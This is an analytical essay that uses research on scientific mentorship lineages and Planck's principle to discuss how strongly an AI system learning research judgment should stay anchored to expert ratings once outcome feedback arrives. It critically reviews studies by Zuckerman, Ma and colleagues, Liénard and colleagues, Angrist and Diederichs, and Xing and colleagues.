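# What Scientific Mentorship and Planck's Principle Suggest About Anchoring AI Research Judgment

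## From imitation to independent judgment: the ideas being compared

Research judgment, which scientists often call research taste, is the ability to tell which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. Most scientists acquire it by copying the choices of a more experienced scientist for some years, then choosing for themselves and seeing how their choices turn out. Developers can train an AI system in the same order, first on experts' judgments of which projects look promising and then on the results of projects. If they do, they have to decide how far to let the results move the system away from the experts' judgments.

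Two lines of research on human scientists bear on the answer. Studies of mentorship trace what students adopt from their teachers and how far they later diverge. Other studies test Planck's principle, named after the physicist Max Planck, which holds that new scientific ideas win because their opponents die and a new generation grows up with them. It is probably too simple to read the mentorship studies as favoring staying close to the experts, or Planck's principle as favoring getting away from them, partly because the principle combines several claims.

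A learner's *anchor* is the body of expert judgment that it starts from and stays close to as it learns from results. For a doctoral student, the anchor is mostly the supervisor's habits of choice; for an AI system, it might be several thousand project ratings by working scientists. *Outcome feedback* is information about how research turned out, such as whether an experiment worked, whether another laboratory replicated the finding, or whether later papers cited it. *Anchor strength* is how much outcome feedback it takes to move the learner away from its anchor. Suppose two students have learned from their supervisors that a certain kind of experiment is a waste of time, and both then see such experiments succeed. One changes her mind after three successes and the other after thirty. The slower student's anchor is about ten times as strong, which in statistical terms means that her prior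 is equivalent to more observations.

Research judgment is hard to learn from results alone, without experts, mostly because results come slowly and are few. The AI researcher Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises*, suggests that beginners write down research ideas and have a mentor they respect rate each one. He says these ratings are generally worse feedback than carrying out the idea, but a beginner can get orders of magnitude more of them.

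Some AI training already contains a rough version of an anchor. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict which of two papers from the same field and year had drawn more citations. The training rewards correct predictions and subtracts a penalty as the model drifts from a reference model, with an adjustable number setting the penalty's weight. This resembles an expert anchor only loosely, because a reference model is not a panel of experts. Citations arrive after the research, so they count as outcome feedback, but Tong and colleagues describe them as a community verdict, which also makes them a kind of expert opinion. Unlike the failure of an experiment, they depend on what other scientists choose to cite. A system that leaves its original experts to follow citations may therefore still be following expert opinion, only from a much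 larger group.

### Learning a craft from a master

In the best-known account of why scientists begin by copying, Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued that nobody can write all the rules down. *Tacit knowledge* is skill and judgment that people pass on by working together and never fully put into words. In a passage from *Personal Knowledge* quoted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, the apprentice trusts the master before he can explain why the master's way works. He watches and imitates, and he "unconsciously picks up the rules of the art", including some that the master does not know he is following. Polanyi acknowledges that the apprentice has to give up criticism while he imitates.

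An apprentice therefore can't easily take the master's good habits and leave the bad ones, because he doesn't yet see them as separate habits. Training an AI system on experts' ratings adds a further difficulty, because the system gets the verdicts without the experience of working in the lab. It might infer many unspoken rules from enough verdicts, but only those that affect the verdicts.

Polanyi did not want the apprentice to stay obedient. Times Higher Education quotes another line from the same book, in which he describes the scientist's methods as maxims of an art that each scientist applies "in his own original way to the problems of his own choice." In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) likened the scientific community to a body politic and described how obedience and dissent fit together in it. He wrote that scientific authorities suppress apparent evidence against the accepted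 view of nature, yet give their highest honors to discoveries that change that view. Clerestory's *Walking the Planck* (2020) quotes his summary, that tradition enforces its teachings in general so as to cultivate "their subversion in the particular." Mars Hill Audio quotes a companion sentence, that professional standards must impose discipline "and at the same time encourage rebellion against it."

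Polanyi's account is philosophical and not based on measurements, but it suggests that anchor strength need not be a single number. A student could keep closely to the supervisor's standards of evidence while moving freely away from the supervisor's topics.

To collect data on mentorship, researchers study *mentorship lineages*, chains of scientists in which each trained the next. A *protégé* is a scientist whom a given mentor trained (some studies say mentee or advisee), and *topic divergence* is how far the protégé's research topics lie from the mentor's. Lineages are convenient to study because universities record who supervised whom, but those records may not show where a scientist's judgment came from. Planck studied in Berlin under Hermann von Helmholtz and Gustav Kirchhoff, but he says in his *Scientific Autobiography and Other Papers* that their lectures brought him no perceptible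 gain. He was formed instead by Rudolf Clausius's treatises on heat, which he found through his own reading. Clausius never answered his letters and was not at home when Planck went to Bonn to see him, so a chart of who taught whom would include Helmholtz and Kirchhoff but omit Clausius.

Students can also influence their mentors. Planck credits his closest pupil, Max von Laue, with convincing him of a result about the entropy of light beams.

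### Planck's remark and the quarrel behind it

Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins "because its opponents eventually die" and the next generation already knows it, not because it persuades those opponents. His autobiography appeared in German in 1948, a year after his death, and in Frank Gaynor's English translation, *Scientific Autobiography and Other Papers*, in 1949.

The English version of Planck's remark is a little harsher than the German. Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth* prints the original, in which the verb *pflegt* makes it a statement about what usually happens. Planck also hedged in an earlier version, a lecture to German engineers in Berlin on 17 February 1933 titled *Ursprung und Auswirkung wissenschaftlicher Ideen* ("Origin and Effect of Scientific Ideas"). He said there that an important innovation *rarely* converts its opponents, and that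 "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul." In a conclusion people seldom quote, he argued that schools matter a great deal because the future lies with the young, and that they should teach thorough method before anything fashionable. In the English text of the lecture, printed in his book *The New Science*, he calls it extremely dangerous for intermediate schools to take up relativity or quantum theory. So Planck wanted beginners to have a firm grounding in settled material, but he also warned that routine fails in any case that falls outside the rule.

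Planck's remark in his autobiography closes his account of a dispute about heat that predated quantum theory. Planck held, with Clausius, that heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one differs in kind from a weight sinking to the ground, because nothing can completely undo the flow of heat. The "energetics" school around Wilhelm Ostwald and Georg Helm treated the two as perfectly analogous. Planck recalls that his arguments were sound but could not get a hearing against the authority of Ostwald, Helm and Ernst Mach. Many readers assume he was complaining about the reception of quantum theory, which he began in 1900. Edge's *Science Advances By Funerals* suggests this, then points out that quantum theory did not really need anyone to die. Polanyi wrote that its final acceptance took eleven years.

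By Planck's own account, an argument from outside the quarrel settled it. Ludwig Boltzmann's atomic theory explained the one-way flow of heat as a matter of probability, like two powders mixing in a shaken jar. In the 1933 lecture, Planck says that experiments brought atomism rapid success toward the end of the nineteenth century. He doesn't attribute the outcome to anyone's death in either account, so the story doesn't quite support the moral.

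Planck's own career fits the moral even less well. He admits that he had been "to a certain extent even hostile" to atomic theory, because he took the growth of entropy (roughly, the measure of how far an irreversible process has gone) to be a law without exceptions, while Boltzmann treated it as a law of probability. In October 1900 he presented a new formula for heat radiation. His colleague Heinrich Rubens checked it against measurements that same night and found that it agreed at every point. To explain why the formula worked, Planck, then 42, took up Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability. In the terms above, he had a strong anchor and outcome feedback moved him, but the change took years, and he spent several more trying to fit his discovery back into classical physics.

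### Resistance, replacement and obstruction

Planck's sentence runs together three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

Planck's principle includes a claim about individuals, that older scientists resist new ideas more than younger ones do. Charles Darwin suggested a reason in the *Origin of Species* when he wrote that he did not expect to convince experienced naturalists, whose minds held a multitude of facts that they had long viewed from the opposite standpoint. The historian Thomas Kuhn later quoted this passage beside Planck's. To test for resistance, a researcher needs the ages of many scientists in one field and the dates on which each accepted or rejected the same idea. The researcher also has to separate the effect of age from the effects of related factors, such as having built a career on the old theory. A study limited to ideas that later won can't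 distinguish stubbornness from good sense, because it omits the bad ideas that the same scientists were right to reject. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, note that earlier tests found little empirical support for the claim.

Replacement is the claim that a whole field changes because people leave and others arrive, not because anyone changes their mind. This could hold even if the young were as stubborn as the old. Testing it requires counting who left, who arrived and what they believed. Imagine a field of 100 scientists in which 20 accept a new theory, and ten years later 80 do. In the meantime, 30 opponents have retired or died, and 30 newcomers who accept the theory have replaced them. Replacement accounts for 30 of the 60 extra believers, so the other 30 must have changed their minds. Without such counts, the speed of a change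 is only a rough guide. Polanyi's figure for quantum theory is eleven years, which is much shorter than a career, so conversion must account for a good part of that change. Kuhn wrote that Copernicus's system made few converts for almost a century after his death, so the deaths of several generations of opponents were evidently not enough to get it accepted.

Eminent people can also obstruct a new idea by holding others back. Obstruction concerns power and reputation more than belief, and it can happen even when nobody is slow to change their mind. The new idea may already have able supporters who can't get funding or a hearing, or who see the eminent name in the field and decide to work on something else. Most of what Planck complained about was obstruction, which surveys of opinion by age would not detect. To study it, a researcher needs an event that removes an eminent person for reasons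 unrelated to the state of the field, along with similar fields where no such event occurred. Azoulay and colleagues therefore studied the premature deaths of star scientists.

Eminent scientists also help younger ones get positions. Planck suspected that he lost the first prize in a competition at Göttingen because he had sided with Helmholtz against a Göttingen professor, Wilhelm Weber. The same stand won him goodwill in Berlin. When Kirchhoff died, the Berlin faculty recommended Planck to replace him, and Planck took over the post in 1889, although Kirchhoff had expressly disapproved of his dissertation. As in Planck's principle, a critic's death made room for a younger scientist, but Planck got the post partly because Helmholtz thought well of him.

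The three claims suggest different repairs for AI. Resistance depends on how strongly a single learner is anchored, so developers could weaken the anchor. If change among human scientists comes mainly through replacement, it might be better to train a new system on newer experts than to keep trying to change an old one. Obstruction would be a concern if many laboratories relied on one system to decide which projects go ahead, and weakening that system's anchor would not by itself give anyone else a say.

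### What citations, prizes and other yardsticks miss

Nearly all the evidence on these questions relies on some measure of good research, usually the number of citations a paper receives. Raw counts favor older papers and crowded fields. Comparing papers from the same field and year, as Tong and colleagues do, corrects much of that bias, but it doesn't account for papers that are recognized late. They formally define a paper's impact as the total citations expected over its whole future, but any actual count has to stop at some date. Planck finished his dissertation on entropy in 1879 and described its effect on the physicists of the day as nil; he thought Helmholtz had probably not even read it. Judged by its citations in the 1880s, the dissertation would very likely have looked like a failure.

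A more serious problem with using citation counts here is that the people who cite are the same community whose openness is in question. If a field ignores a good idea, a low citation count reflects the neglect without showing that it was a mistake.

Prizes are decided by fewer people who read more closely, but those people have loyalties. At Göttingen, Planck received second prize even though no entry beat his, and the other two entries got nothing. The judges wrote that they had to withhold approval from his remarks on Weber's law, and Weber was their colleague. Planck's explanation comes from a disappointed entrant, but the judges' wording gives it some support. Prizes are also scarce and tend to come late, so they are of little use for judging ordinary scientists or recent work.

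Two newer measures are meant to capture the kind of contribution a paper makes. *Disruption* is a citation measure of whether a paper displaces the work it builds on. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without citing its sources, and low if they cite both. The score also depends on how many references authors customarily list and on gaps in the database, and a wrong idea that becomes fashionable can score high. *Novelty* measures whether a paper combines ideas that nobody had combined before, usually by looking for unfamiliar pairings of keywords or of journals in the reference list. An unfamiliar pairing can be worthless, however, and Tong and colleagues cite human evaluations in which language models had trouble telling promising directions from superficially novel but trivial ideas.

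Errors in these measures can affect a study twice, since researchers also use them to decide who is eminent. A *star scientist* belongs to a field's small elite, as measured by funding, citations, prizes or academy membership. Azoulay and colleagues count 12,935 stars in the academic life sciences, roughly 5 percent of the relevant workforce. They include anyone who meets at least one of several criteria, including heavy funding, high citations, many patents and early-career prizes.

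Even with a perfect measure of success, a study could mislead if it counted only people who stayed in science. Suppose 100 protégés keep working on their mentors' topics and 100 choose their own. In the first group, 80 remain in science and average 40 citations each. In the second, only 10 remain, and they average 100. A study of working scientists would find that the independent ones average two and a half times as many citations. But if those who dropped out earned no citations, the average over everyone who started is 32 for the first group and 10 for the second, which would favor advising a new student to stay with the mentor's topic. These numbers are invented, but real careers do end early, sometimes for reasons unrelated to merit. Planck waited years in Munich for a professorship, and he suspected that the offer from Kiel finally came because the physics professor there was a close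 friend of his father.

Causation can also run in the other direction, since success gives a scientist the freedom to change topics. Or a third factor may explain both. Talented students, for example, may find better mentors and also be more likely to go their own way. Adjusting for early publications or university rank helps account for differences that researchers can observe, but they mostly can't observe talent. The same problem affects an AI system that learns from published papers, because the projects that scientists abandoned are missing from the record.

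## What protégés inherit from eminent mentors

For *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States. She also traced the careers of 92 laureates who had done their prizewinning research in the country and found that 48 had worked as students or assistants under another laureate. The laureates she interviewed said they had learned some facts and techniques from their masters, but had mostly absorbed the masters' standards for good work and sense of which problems were important. This is close to what Polanyi thought an apprentice learns from a master.

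Zuckerman interviewed only winners, though. The same masters also trained scientists who never won a Nobel Prize, and who might have described the same lessons. The figure of 48 out of 92 has a similar weakness, because it doesn't count the equally good scientists who studied under laureates and never won. LSE's *Nobel dynasties* (2024) attempts that comparison for economics, using lists of people who could have won. Having a laureate as a teacher improves an economist's chances overall, but lowers them among people already worthy of the prize. Presumably the connection helps mainly with getting considered. Candidates who had taught a laureate had the best prospects, and in many cases the student had won first. In a family tree without dates, those cases would look like evidence of the teacher's influence.

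Zuckerman thought teaching was only part of the explanation. *Social stratification in science* (2024), a study of elite British scientists, recounts her explanation of how these lineages form. Eminent scientists look for outstanding students while ambitious students look for the leaders of their field, a process she named "bilateral associative selection." The masters then encourage their apprentices to take on big problems, even risky ones. Apprentices who do well early get better access to money and equipment, and years later their masters may nominate them for a Nobel Prize and lobby for them, often strenuously. In one of her counts, ten masters accounted for 30 of the 71 American laureates. Such a pedigree may reflect what the master taught, the talent that led the master to accept the student, or the master's later support for the student's nomination.

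It is hard to say how much the nomination letters matter. A laureate interviewed by Web of Stories suspects that people influenced the Nobel committees in a couple of instances, but thinks it matters more that the craft of research "is not learned in books." The historian Elisabeth Crawford argued that little separates American laureates from other leading scientists except a series of decisions made in Sweden. Zuckerman agreed that many scientists without the prize were the equals of those who had it. If so, a former master's nomination could easily decide between two candidates of equal merit.

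### Students of mentors who had not yet won

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to separate teaching from selection with far more data. They combined official thesis records with crowdsourced academic family trees to follow 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published 1,167,518 papers between 1960 and 2017. The ideal experiment would randomly assign equally gifted students to mentors, but that could damage the students' careers. Ma and colleagues instead assumed that mentors with equal records and reputations attract equally gifted students.

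Ma and colleagues therefore grouped mentors who were similar on 11 attributes: discipline, gender, year of first publication, number of papers, citations, h-index (a combined measure of output and citations), the standing of the journals they published in, number of students, number of coauthors, topic expertise and the rank of their university. Each group contained one mentor who would later win a scientific prize. For attributes that change over a career, they matched the mentors year by year, from the mentors' first publications up to the year of that prize. They could then compare the future prizewinner's students with those of the other mentors in the group.

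Ma and colleagues used *future* prizewinners because a prize changes who applies to a laboratory and raises the reputation of everyone working there. A student who graduated before the prize could not have chosen the mentor because of it, but the mentor presumably already had the skills that would earn it. As a stricter test, the researchers repeated the comparison with only students who graduated at least ten years before the prize.

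They summarize the difference as a two- to fourfold rise in the protégé's chances of success, but the size depends a lot on the outcome and the method. The table gives the ratios between the future prizewinners' protégés and the others.

| Outcome for the protégé | Raw ratio, graduated before the prize | Raw ratio, graduated 10+ years before | Ratio after statistical adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
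| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Elected to the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| High citation impact | 1.8 | 2.0 | not reported |

The adjusted figures come from regressions that compare protégés within matched groups and control for factors such as the mentor's citations, the protégé's university and the protégé's own citations. Given the published standard errors, the data are compatible with a ratio from about 1.5 to 2.9 for prizes, and from barely above 1 to about 2 for academy election. The regressions may also adjust for too much. If a mentor's teaching leads a protégé to write papers that are cited more, then controlling for the protégé's citations removes part of the benefit the regression is supposed to measure. Leaving causation aside, the best figure for the association with prizes is therefore probably between 2 and 5.

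For about the first ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' protégés published less than the other group and were cited less, averaging 28 citations a year against 37. After that they overtook the others. In Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), Brian Uzzi suggests that solid, uncontroversial work is easier to publish, while the value of more controversial work takes time to emerge. His explanation fits Zuckerman's picture of masters who push their students toward risky problems. It also implies that early feedback on outcomes could have misled these students. If a mentor had given a student a taste for slow, difficult problems, eight years of watching her citation count would have given her good reason to abandon it, shortly before it began to bring her more citations.

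### The successful ones worked on something else

Among all the protégés, those who worked on different topics from their mentor were more likely to win prizes and to enter the National Academy. So were those who wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. Ma and colleagues estimate that writing every paper with the mentor, rather than none, lowers the log odds of winning a prize by 1.5, which cuts the odds by more than three-quarters.

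Many scientists would have expected the opposite, since rising stars often take over a famous advisor's hit topic. Mentors seem to share that expectation. Ma and colleagues cite an older survey in which 62 highly productive mentors "overwhelmingly nominated as their most successful protégés" people whose careers were essentially identical to their own. If eminent scientists judge promise partly by resemblance to themselves, a learner trained on their verdicts would pick up that bias along with whatever they know.

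Uzzi argues that if mentors had mainly passed on expertise in a subject, the protégés who stayed with that subject should have done best. Since they didn't, he and his colleagues think the mentors passed on tacit knowledge that also works on new subjects, such as how to select a problem, frame a question or answer a referee. This inference is reasonable and agrees with what Zuckerman's laureates said, but Ma and colleagues did not observe any of these skills. They call for research to measure them directly.

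The same pattern has less interesting explanations. Readers and prize juries may give the senior author most of the credit for joint papers, a possibility that Ma and colleagues raise. The share of joint papers also depends on how long a career lasts. Suppose two protégés each write ten papers with their mentor. One leaves research after 20 papers, so half of her work is joint. The other writes 200 papers, so her share is 5 percent. The second is far more likely to win a prize, but only because she kept working, and in a regression the difference could easily look like an effect of her independence.

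According to Kellogg Insight, the most successful protégés studied under a future prizewinner and then moved to another subject. The main regressions show a separate advantage for each, but they don't test whether independence benefits future prizewinners' students more than other students. Moving further from the mentor's topics isn't always better, since other research finds that success peaks at a moderate distance and that some overlap helps in winning early funding.

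### Learning from two mentors

Many life scientists train under one mentor for the doctorate and another as a postdoctoral researcher. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied how the two mentors' influences combine. Their data came from the Academic Family Tree, a website where volunteers record who trained whom, and about 62 percent of their cases involve neuroscientists. They report 18,856 researchers, but that figure counts triplets of a trainee, a graduate mentor and a postdoctoral mentor. Some trainees had several mentors and appear in more than one triplet, so there are 12,853 different trainees.

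Their measure of success was whether a trainee went on to train others and, if so, how many per decade. In life science this is a fair sign of holding a permanent research job, because nearly every laboratory head supervises students, but it is a poor measure of research quality. Sixty percent of the trainees trained no one and so counted as unsuccessful, although some of them may have found research jobs that involved no training.

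Liénard and colleagues measured how similar two scientists' work was by converting the abstracts of their papers into lists of word frequencies, reducing each list to 400 numbers, and comparing the averages. They left out papers the two had written together, because these would have made any pair look similar. Compared with other trainees, those who went on to become mentors did work more similar to that of each of their two mentors, but the two mentors' work was less similar to each other. Liénard and colleagues conclude that trainees benefit from learning from people with different expertise and combining what they teach. For example, a student who learns one mentor's methods for recording from neurons and another's mathematical models can do work that neither mentor would have done.

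They then built a statistical model of the 2,109 triplets that had complete enough records and in which the trainee had finished by 2007, early enough to have had time to train others. Each additional person a postdoctoral mentor trained per decade was associated with 8.9 percent higher odds that the protégé would continue in academia. The postdoctoral mentor's characteristics were generally stronger predictors than the graduate mentor's. The odds were still higher when the two mentors were dissimilar, and also when the trainee's work resembled the postdoctoral mentor's. Resemblance to the graduate mentor's work did not improve the model's predictions. The evidence that successful trainees combine both influences therefore comes mostly from the simpler comparison, which doesn't adjust for other differences between trainees.

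Liénard and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit of different mentors could be social, since a trainee with two unrelated mentors knows two sets of potential employers. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) describe diverse mentorship as a high-risk, high-gain strategy. In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, they studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and neighboring parts of physics and chemistry. Students whose PhD supervisors had diverse expertise were more likely to later supervise many students of their own, but also more likely to supervise none.

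The disagreement may arise partly because Liénard and colleagues included only people who had reached a postdoctoral position. Students who failed to reconcile two supervisors during the PhD would often have left before then. The two kinds of variety also differ, since a student with two PhD supervisors has to satisfy both at once, whereas a postdoctoral researcher has usually finished with the first mentor before starting with the second.

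Liénard and colleagues also found that trainees whose later papers stayed close to their mentors' work, especially the postdoctoral mentor's, were more likely to remain in academia. Ma and colleagues looked at winning a prize or entering the National Academy, which is much harder than keeping a research job, so the apparent contradiction between the two findings may not be real. Staying close to a mentor's work could easily help a young scientist remain in research, while moving away from it helps an established one stand out.

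### Selection into good laboratories

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because good mentors and good students choose each other. If the students of eminent scientists mostly arrived with good judgment, a new learner who copies an expert's choices will gain less judgment than the academic family trees suggest.

Matching can remove differences that appear in the records. The eminent mentors' protégés can't have done better simply because their mentors had higher citation counts or taught at better universities, since the lookalike mentors had the same advantages. Ma and colleagues also compared the students' first jobs to check that the two groups of students were alike. In both groups, just over 5 percent went to universities in the first of three tiers and nearly 65 percent to the second. The two groups later advised similar numbers of students, and their IQ scores did not differ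 significantly in a sample with data from Mensa, the high-IQ society.

These checks are fairly weak. Two students can both get jobs at second-tier universities and still differ enormously in how well they choose problems, and IQ is a poor measure of that ability. Ma and colleagues also argue that the slow start of the future prizewinners' students supports their design, because the other group had an early lead and such leads usually grow in science. But the slow start might equally show that the two groups differed from the beginning, with the more patient or ambitious students going to the future prizewinners.

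A more fundamental limitation is that matching on mentors' records cannot remove selection based on qualities the records leave out. The future prizewinner's ability was invisible in the database, but people who knew the field may have seen it clearly. A student could read the papers, visit the laboratories and ask around. Suppose five professors have nearly identical citation counts, but one is doing much deeper work. A student who notices this and applies to that professor already has a good deal of research judgment, and she might have done well under any of the five. The professor can also select for qualities missing from the records by picking the applicant who asks the best questions.

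Family background can help a student make that choice. More than half of the laureates in Zuckerman's study had fathers who were scientists, science teachers, engineers or physicians, and she thought such children were more likely to know which masters were promising. *Social stratification in science* reports a smaller difference in Britain, where two-fifths of the Royal Society fellows who had won a top international award came from higher professional families, compared with about a third of other fellows.

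Liénard and colleagues also tested for selection. They checked whether successful trainees had simply moved up to a more prolific mentor after the PhD, or had moved into a thriving area, and found no significant sign of either. Neither test addresses whether postdoctoral mentors choose better trainees. They can read an applicant's dissertation and papers, while graduate mentors have to guess from grades and letters, so some of their apparent influence may come from better information when hiring.

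Sponsorship is a separate problem that choosing mentors who had not yet won doesn't solve. A student may graduate ten years before the mentor's prize and still benefit afterward from the mentor's nominations. The raw gap in the table is much wider for prizes and academy election than for citations, as one would expect if sponsorship mattered. But a modest advantage in ability would produce a similar pattern without any sponsorship, because a small difference in average ability makes a larger relative difference at higher thresholds. If ability follows a bell curve and one group is better by half a standard deviation, its members are about 1.7 times as likely to reach the level of the other group's top quarter, and about 4.6 times as likely to reach a level that only one in 740 of the other group reaches.

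Ma and colleagues' regressions offer a better clue to sponsorship. Protégés whose mentors belonged to the National Academy of Sciences had about 2.1 times the odds of being elected themselves, compared with 1.4 times for protégés of future prizewinners. Existing members elect new ones, so some of this may well be sponsorship, though members might also be better mentors.

### What happens when advisors move

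Angrist and Diederichs (2025), in *Dissertation Paths*, approached the selection problem differently. They studied 5,682 people who earned PhDs in economics and related subjects at eight elite American universities between 1994 and 2017, and counted the articles each published in well-cited journals over the next six years, which averaged about 1.5. Students did better if their advisors, or their advisors' earlier students, had published more. Students whose theses cited an advisor's work also did better, which suggests that some overlap in interests goes with early success.

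They then asked whether whole departments did better when their advisors were better. To see why this helps, suppose the best five of a department's 20 students always choose the same famous advisor. They would write three articles each under anyone, and the other 15 would write one each. Comparing students makes the famous advisor look three times as good as the rest. But the department averages 1.5 articles per student, and if the advisor contributes nothing, that average will stay the same after he leaves for another university. If he does improve his students' work, the average should fall when he leaves and rise at the department he joins.

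At the level of departments, most of the apparent benefits became too uncertain to count as evidence. Only the advisors' own research output still clearly predicted their students' success. Angrist and Diederichs also followed 385 advisors who had exceptionally successful former students and then changed universities. They found little sign that the new department's graduates published more after the advisor arrived. They conclude that successful advisors attract students likely to succeed "without necessarily boosting their students' chances of success."

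The evidence against mentorship is weaker than that conclusion might suggest. When Angrist and Diederichs compared individual students, they found that if an advisor team's earlier students had averaged one more article, the current student published 0.29 more on average. Comparing departments gave a similar estimate, 0.23. The second estimate is much less precise because averaging over departments leaves less information, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to 0.6. The department comparison can also overstate the advisor's effect, because it removes sorting within a department but not between departments. If a famous arrival attracts stronger applicants to the whole program, their success will be attributed to the advisor.

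Timing makes the two studies hard to compare directly. Angrist and Diederichs stopped counting six years after graduation. In Ma and colleagues' data, the future prizewinners' protégés were still behind at that point, so a six-year study of those scientists would have found that the best mentors did harm. Economics may be different, but Angrist and Diederichs' results can't rule out a benefit that takes more than a decade to appear.

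The economics data do cast some doubt on two of Ma and colleagues' other findings. The first is that protégés did worse when their mentor had many students, which Ma and colleagues connect to how much attention each student gets. Angrist and Diederichs found no penalty for having a busy advisor. The second is that joint work with a mentor holds a student back. Angrist and Diederichs counted only joint papers published by the year of graduation, so that the length of the later career could not affect the measure. They found that students with such a paper published about as much afterward as those without one. Only 187 students had one, so the study could have missed a moderate effect, but the result is a reason for caution about the second finding.

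Angrist and Diederichs cite Fabian Waldinger's study of German mathematics departments after the Nazi government expelled Jewish and politically unwelcome faculty. Waldinger found that PhD students in the affected departments became less successful. Because these students had no say in losing their professors, the study is stronger evidence that eminent faculty help their students than any comparison of students who chose their own advisors. But the departments also lost lecturers, examiners and colleagues, so the students' losses can't all have come from the missing mentors.

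## How far successful protégés move from their mentors' topics

Ma and colleagues found that protégés who left their mentor's topics were more likely to win prizes, and Liénard and colleagues found that those who stayed close were more likely to remain in research. Neither finding shows how far a protégé should move. A chemist who switches to another family of catalysts and one who takes up neuroscience have both changed topic, but the second leaves far more of the mentor's expertise behind. Two large studies measure this distance, and at first they seem to support opposite advice. In one, scientists who end up at a moderate distance from their mentors' topics receive the most citations over a career. In the other, new professors do better in their first ten years the more their research overlaps with their advisor's.

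### Measuring the distance between two careers

*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) analyzed over 500,000 pairs of mentors and mentees in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, who wrote nearly 10 million papers between 1960 and 2021. The pairs come from the Academic Family Tree, which Liénard and colleagues also used, and the citations come from OpenAlex, an open database of publications. The pairs include only about 80,000 scientists, so the same people appear many times, and the study contains less independent evidence than 500,000 separate pairs would provide.

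To identify who studied what, Xing and colleagues built a network for each mentor-mentee pair. Each point is a paper by the mentor or the mentee, and a line joins two papers if a later paper cites both, on the assumption that papers on the same problem tend to be cited together. An algorithm then groups the papers into clusters. To score a grouping, it takes every two papers in the same cluster, adds one point if a line joins them, and subtracts the average number of lines they would share if the lines were placed at random. It searches for the grouping with the highest total. Each cluster of at least ten papers counts as a topic.

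A topic is *new* if only the mentee has published on it. One of the mentor's topics is *primary* if it takes up a larger share of the mentor's papers than the mentor's median topic does, and otherwise it is *secondary*. Suppose a mentor's papers are split among five topics, with shares of 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 percent. Her median topic has 15 percent, so only the first two topics are primary, although they account for 65 percent of her papers. Because these labels describe whole careers, a topic that a mentee started and the mentor joined later would still count as the mentor's, so some of what looks like mentors' influence on students may be students' influence on mentors.

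For the distance between the two scientists, Xing and colleagues count the steps along the lines of the network:

L = (1 / (|E| × |R|)) × Σ d(e, r)

E is the set of the mentee's papers, R is the set of the mentor's papers, and d(e, r) is the number of lines on the shortest route between papers e and r. The distance is 1 if a later paper cites both, and 2 if no later paper cites both but later papers cite each of them alongside the same third paper in the network. If no route connects the two papers, d(e, r) is the length of the longest shortest route in the network. L is the average of d(e, r) over all pairs of a mentee's paper and a mentor's paper.

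This measure has a weakness that could by itself produce part of the result. Papers that few people cite have few links in the citation network, so the routes between them are long. A mentee might therefore look distant from the mentor because nobody noticed the mentee's work, which would make it seem that distance leads to neglect. To check for distortions from the citation network, Xing and colleagues repeated the analysis using only titles and abstracts. They used a language model to turn each paper's text into a list of numbers, then measured how far apart the lists were. The main finding held in all three fields, which is good evidence that it isn't just an artifact of the network.

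### The inverted U

The main finding is that mentees who moved a moderate distance from their mentors' topics gathered the most citations, while those who stayed very close or moved very far gathered fewer.

A moderate move away from a mentor's topics can still mean working mostly on new ones. Xing and colleagues measured what share of each mentee's topics were new, and compared the top 20 percent of mentees by citations with all mentees. The top group was more likely to have more than half of their topics new, but the pattern reversed above a share of 70 to 80 percent. Most of the top group combined some of their mentor's topics with some of their own, and they were slightly less likely than mentees in general to work only on new topics.

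Differences in how much scientists publish could explain part of this inverted U. A scientist with 300 papers will nearly always have at least one topic in common with her mentor and at least one that is new. Someone with 25 papers can have at most two new topics, since each needs ten papers, so it is easier for their topics to be all new or all shared with the mentor. Productive scientists also get more citations, so they would tend to fall in the middle of the range and have high citation totals even if the mix of topics made no difference. The inverted U remains when Xing and colleagues adjust for the number of papers, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

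Successful mentees mostly moved away from their mentors' work through the mentors' secondary topics. In Xing and colleagues' data, mentees in general earned about as much impact from their mentors' primary topics as from secondary ones during the first ten years of their careers. After that, secondary topics brought in more, and from about the twentieth year new topics also brought in more than primary ones. Elite mentees who eventually surpassed their mentors built up impact in secondary topics quickly from the start, and their new topics overtook the primary ones earlier than usual. These mentees seem to have spent relatively little time on the mentor's main subject, where Xing and colleagues had expected mentees to begin before working outward.

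A mentor's side interest may suit a beginner because the mentor knows enough to teach the necessary skills but has not yet written the best papers on it. Readers may also be less likely to credit the mentor for the student's findings. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from direct evidence.

About 60 percent of mentees in chemistry and neuroscience, and 56 percent in physics, never exceeded their mentor's impact in either primary or secondary topics. In chemistry, another 37 percent exceeded it only in secondary topics, and just 1 percent only in primary topics. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because it uses total citations, and primary topics are by definition the ones on which the mentor wrote the most papers. A mentee is therefore at a large disadvantage in those topics, however good her work is.

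Xing and colleagues also found that in chemistry and neuroscience, mentees who wrote more papers with the mentor after the first five years had less impact over their careers. In physics, mentees who wrote many papers with the mentor during the first five years had less impact. In all three fields, however, mentees who had collaborators in common with the mentor had more impact. Belonging to the mentor's circle therefore seems more useful than keeping the mentor as a coauthor. Some of the apparent disadvantage of coauthorship may come from the measure of impact, which divides each paper's citations among its authors and so gives the mentee a smaller share of the citations to every joint paper.

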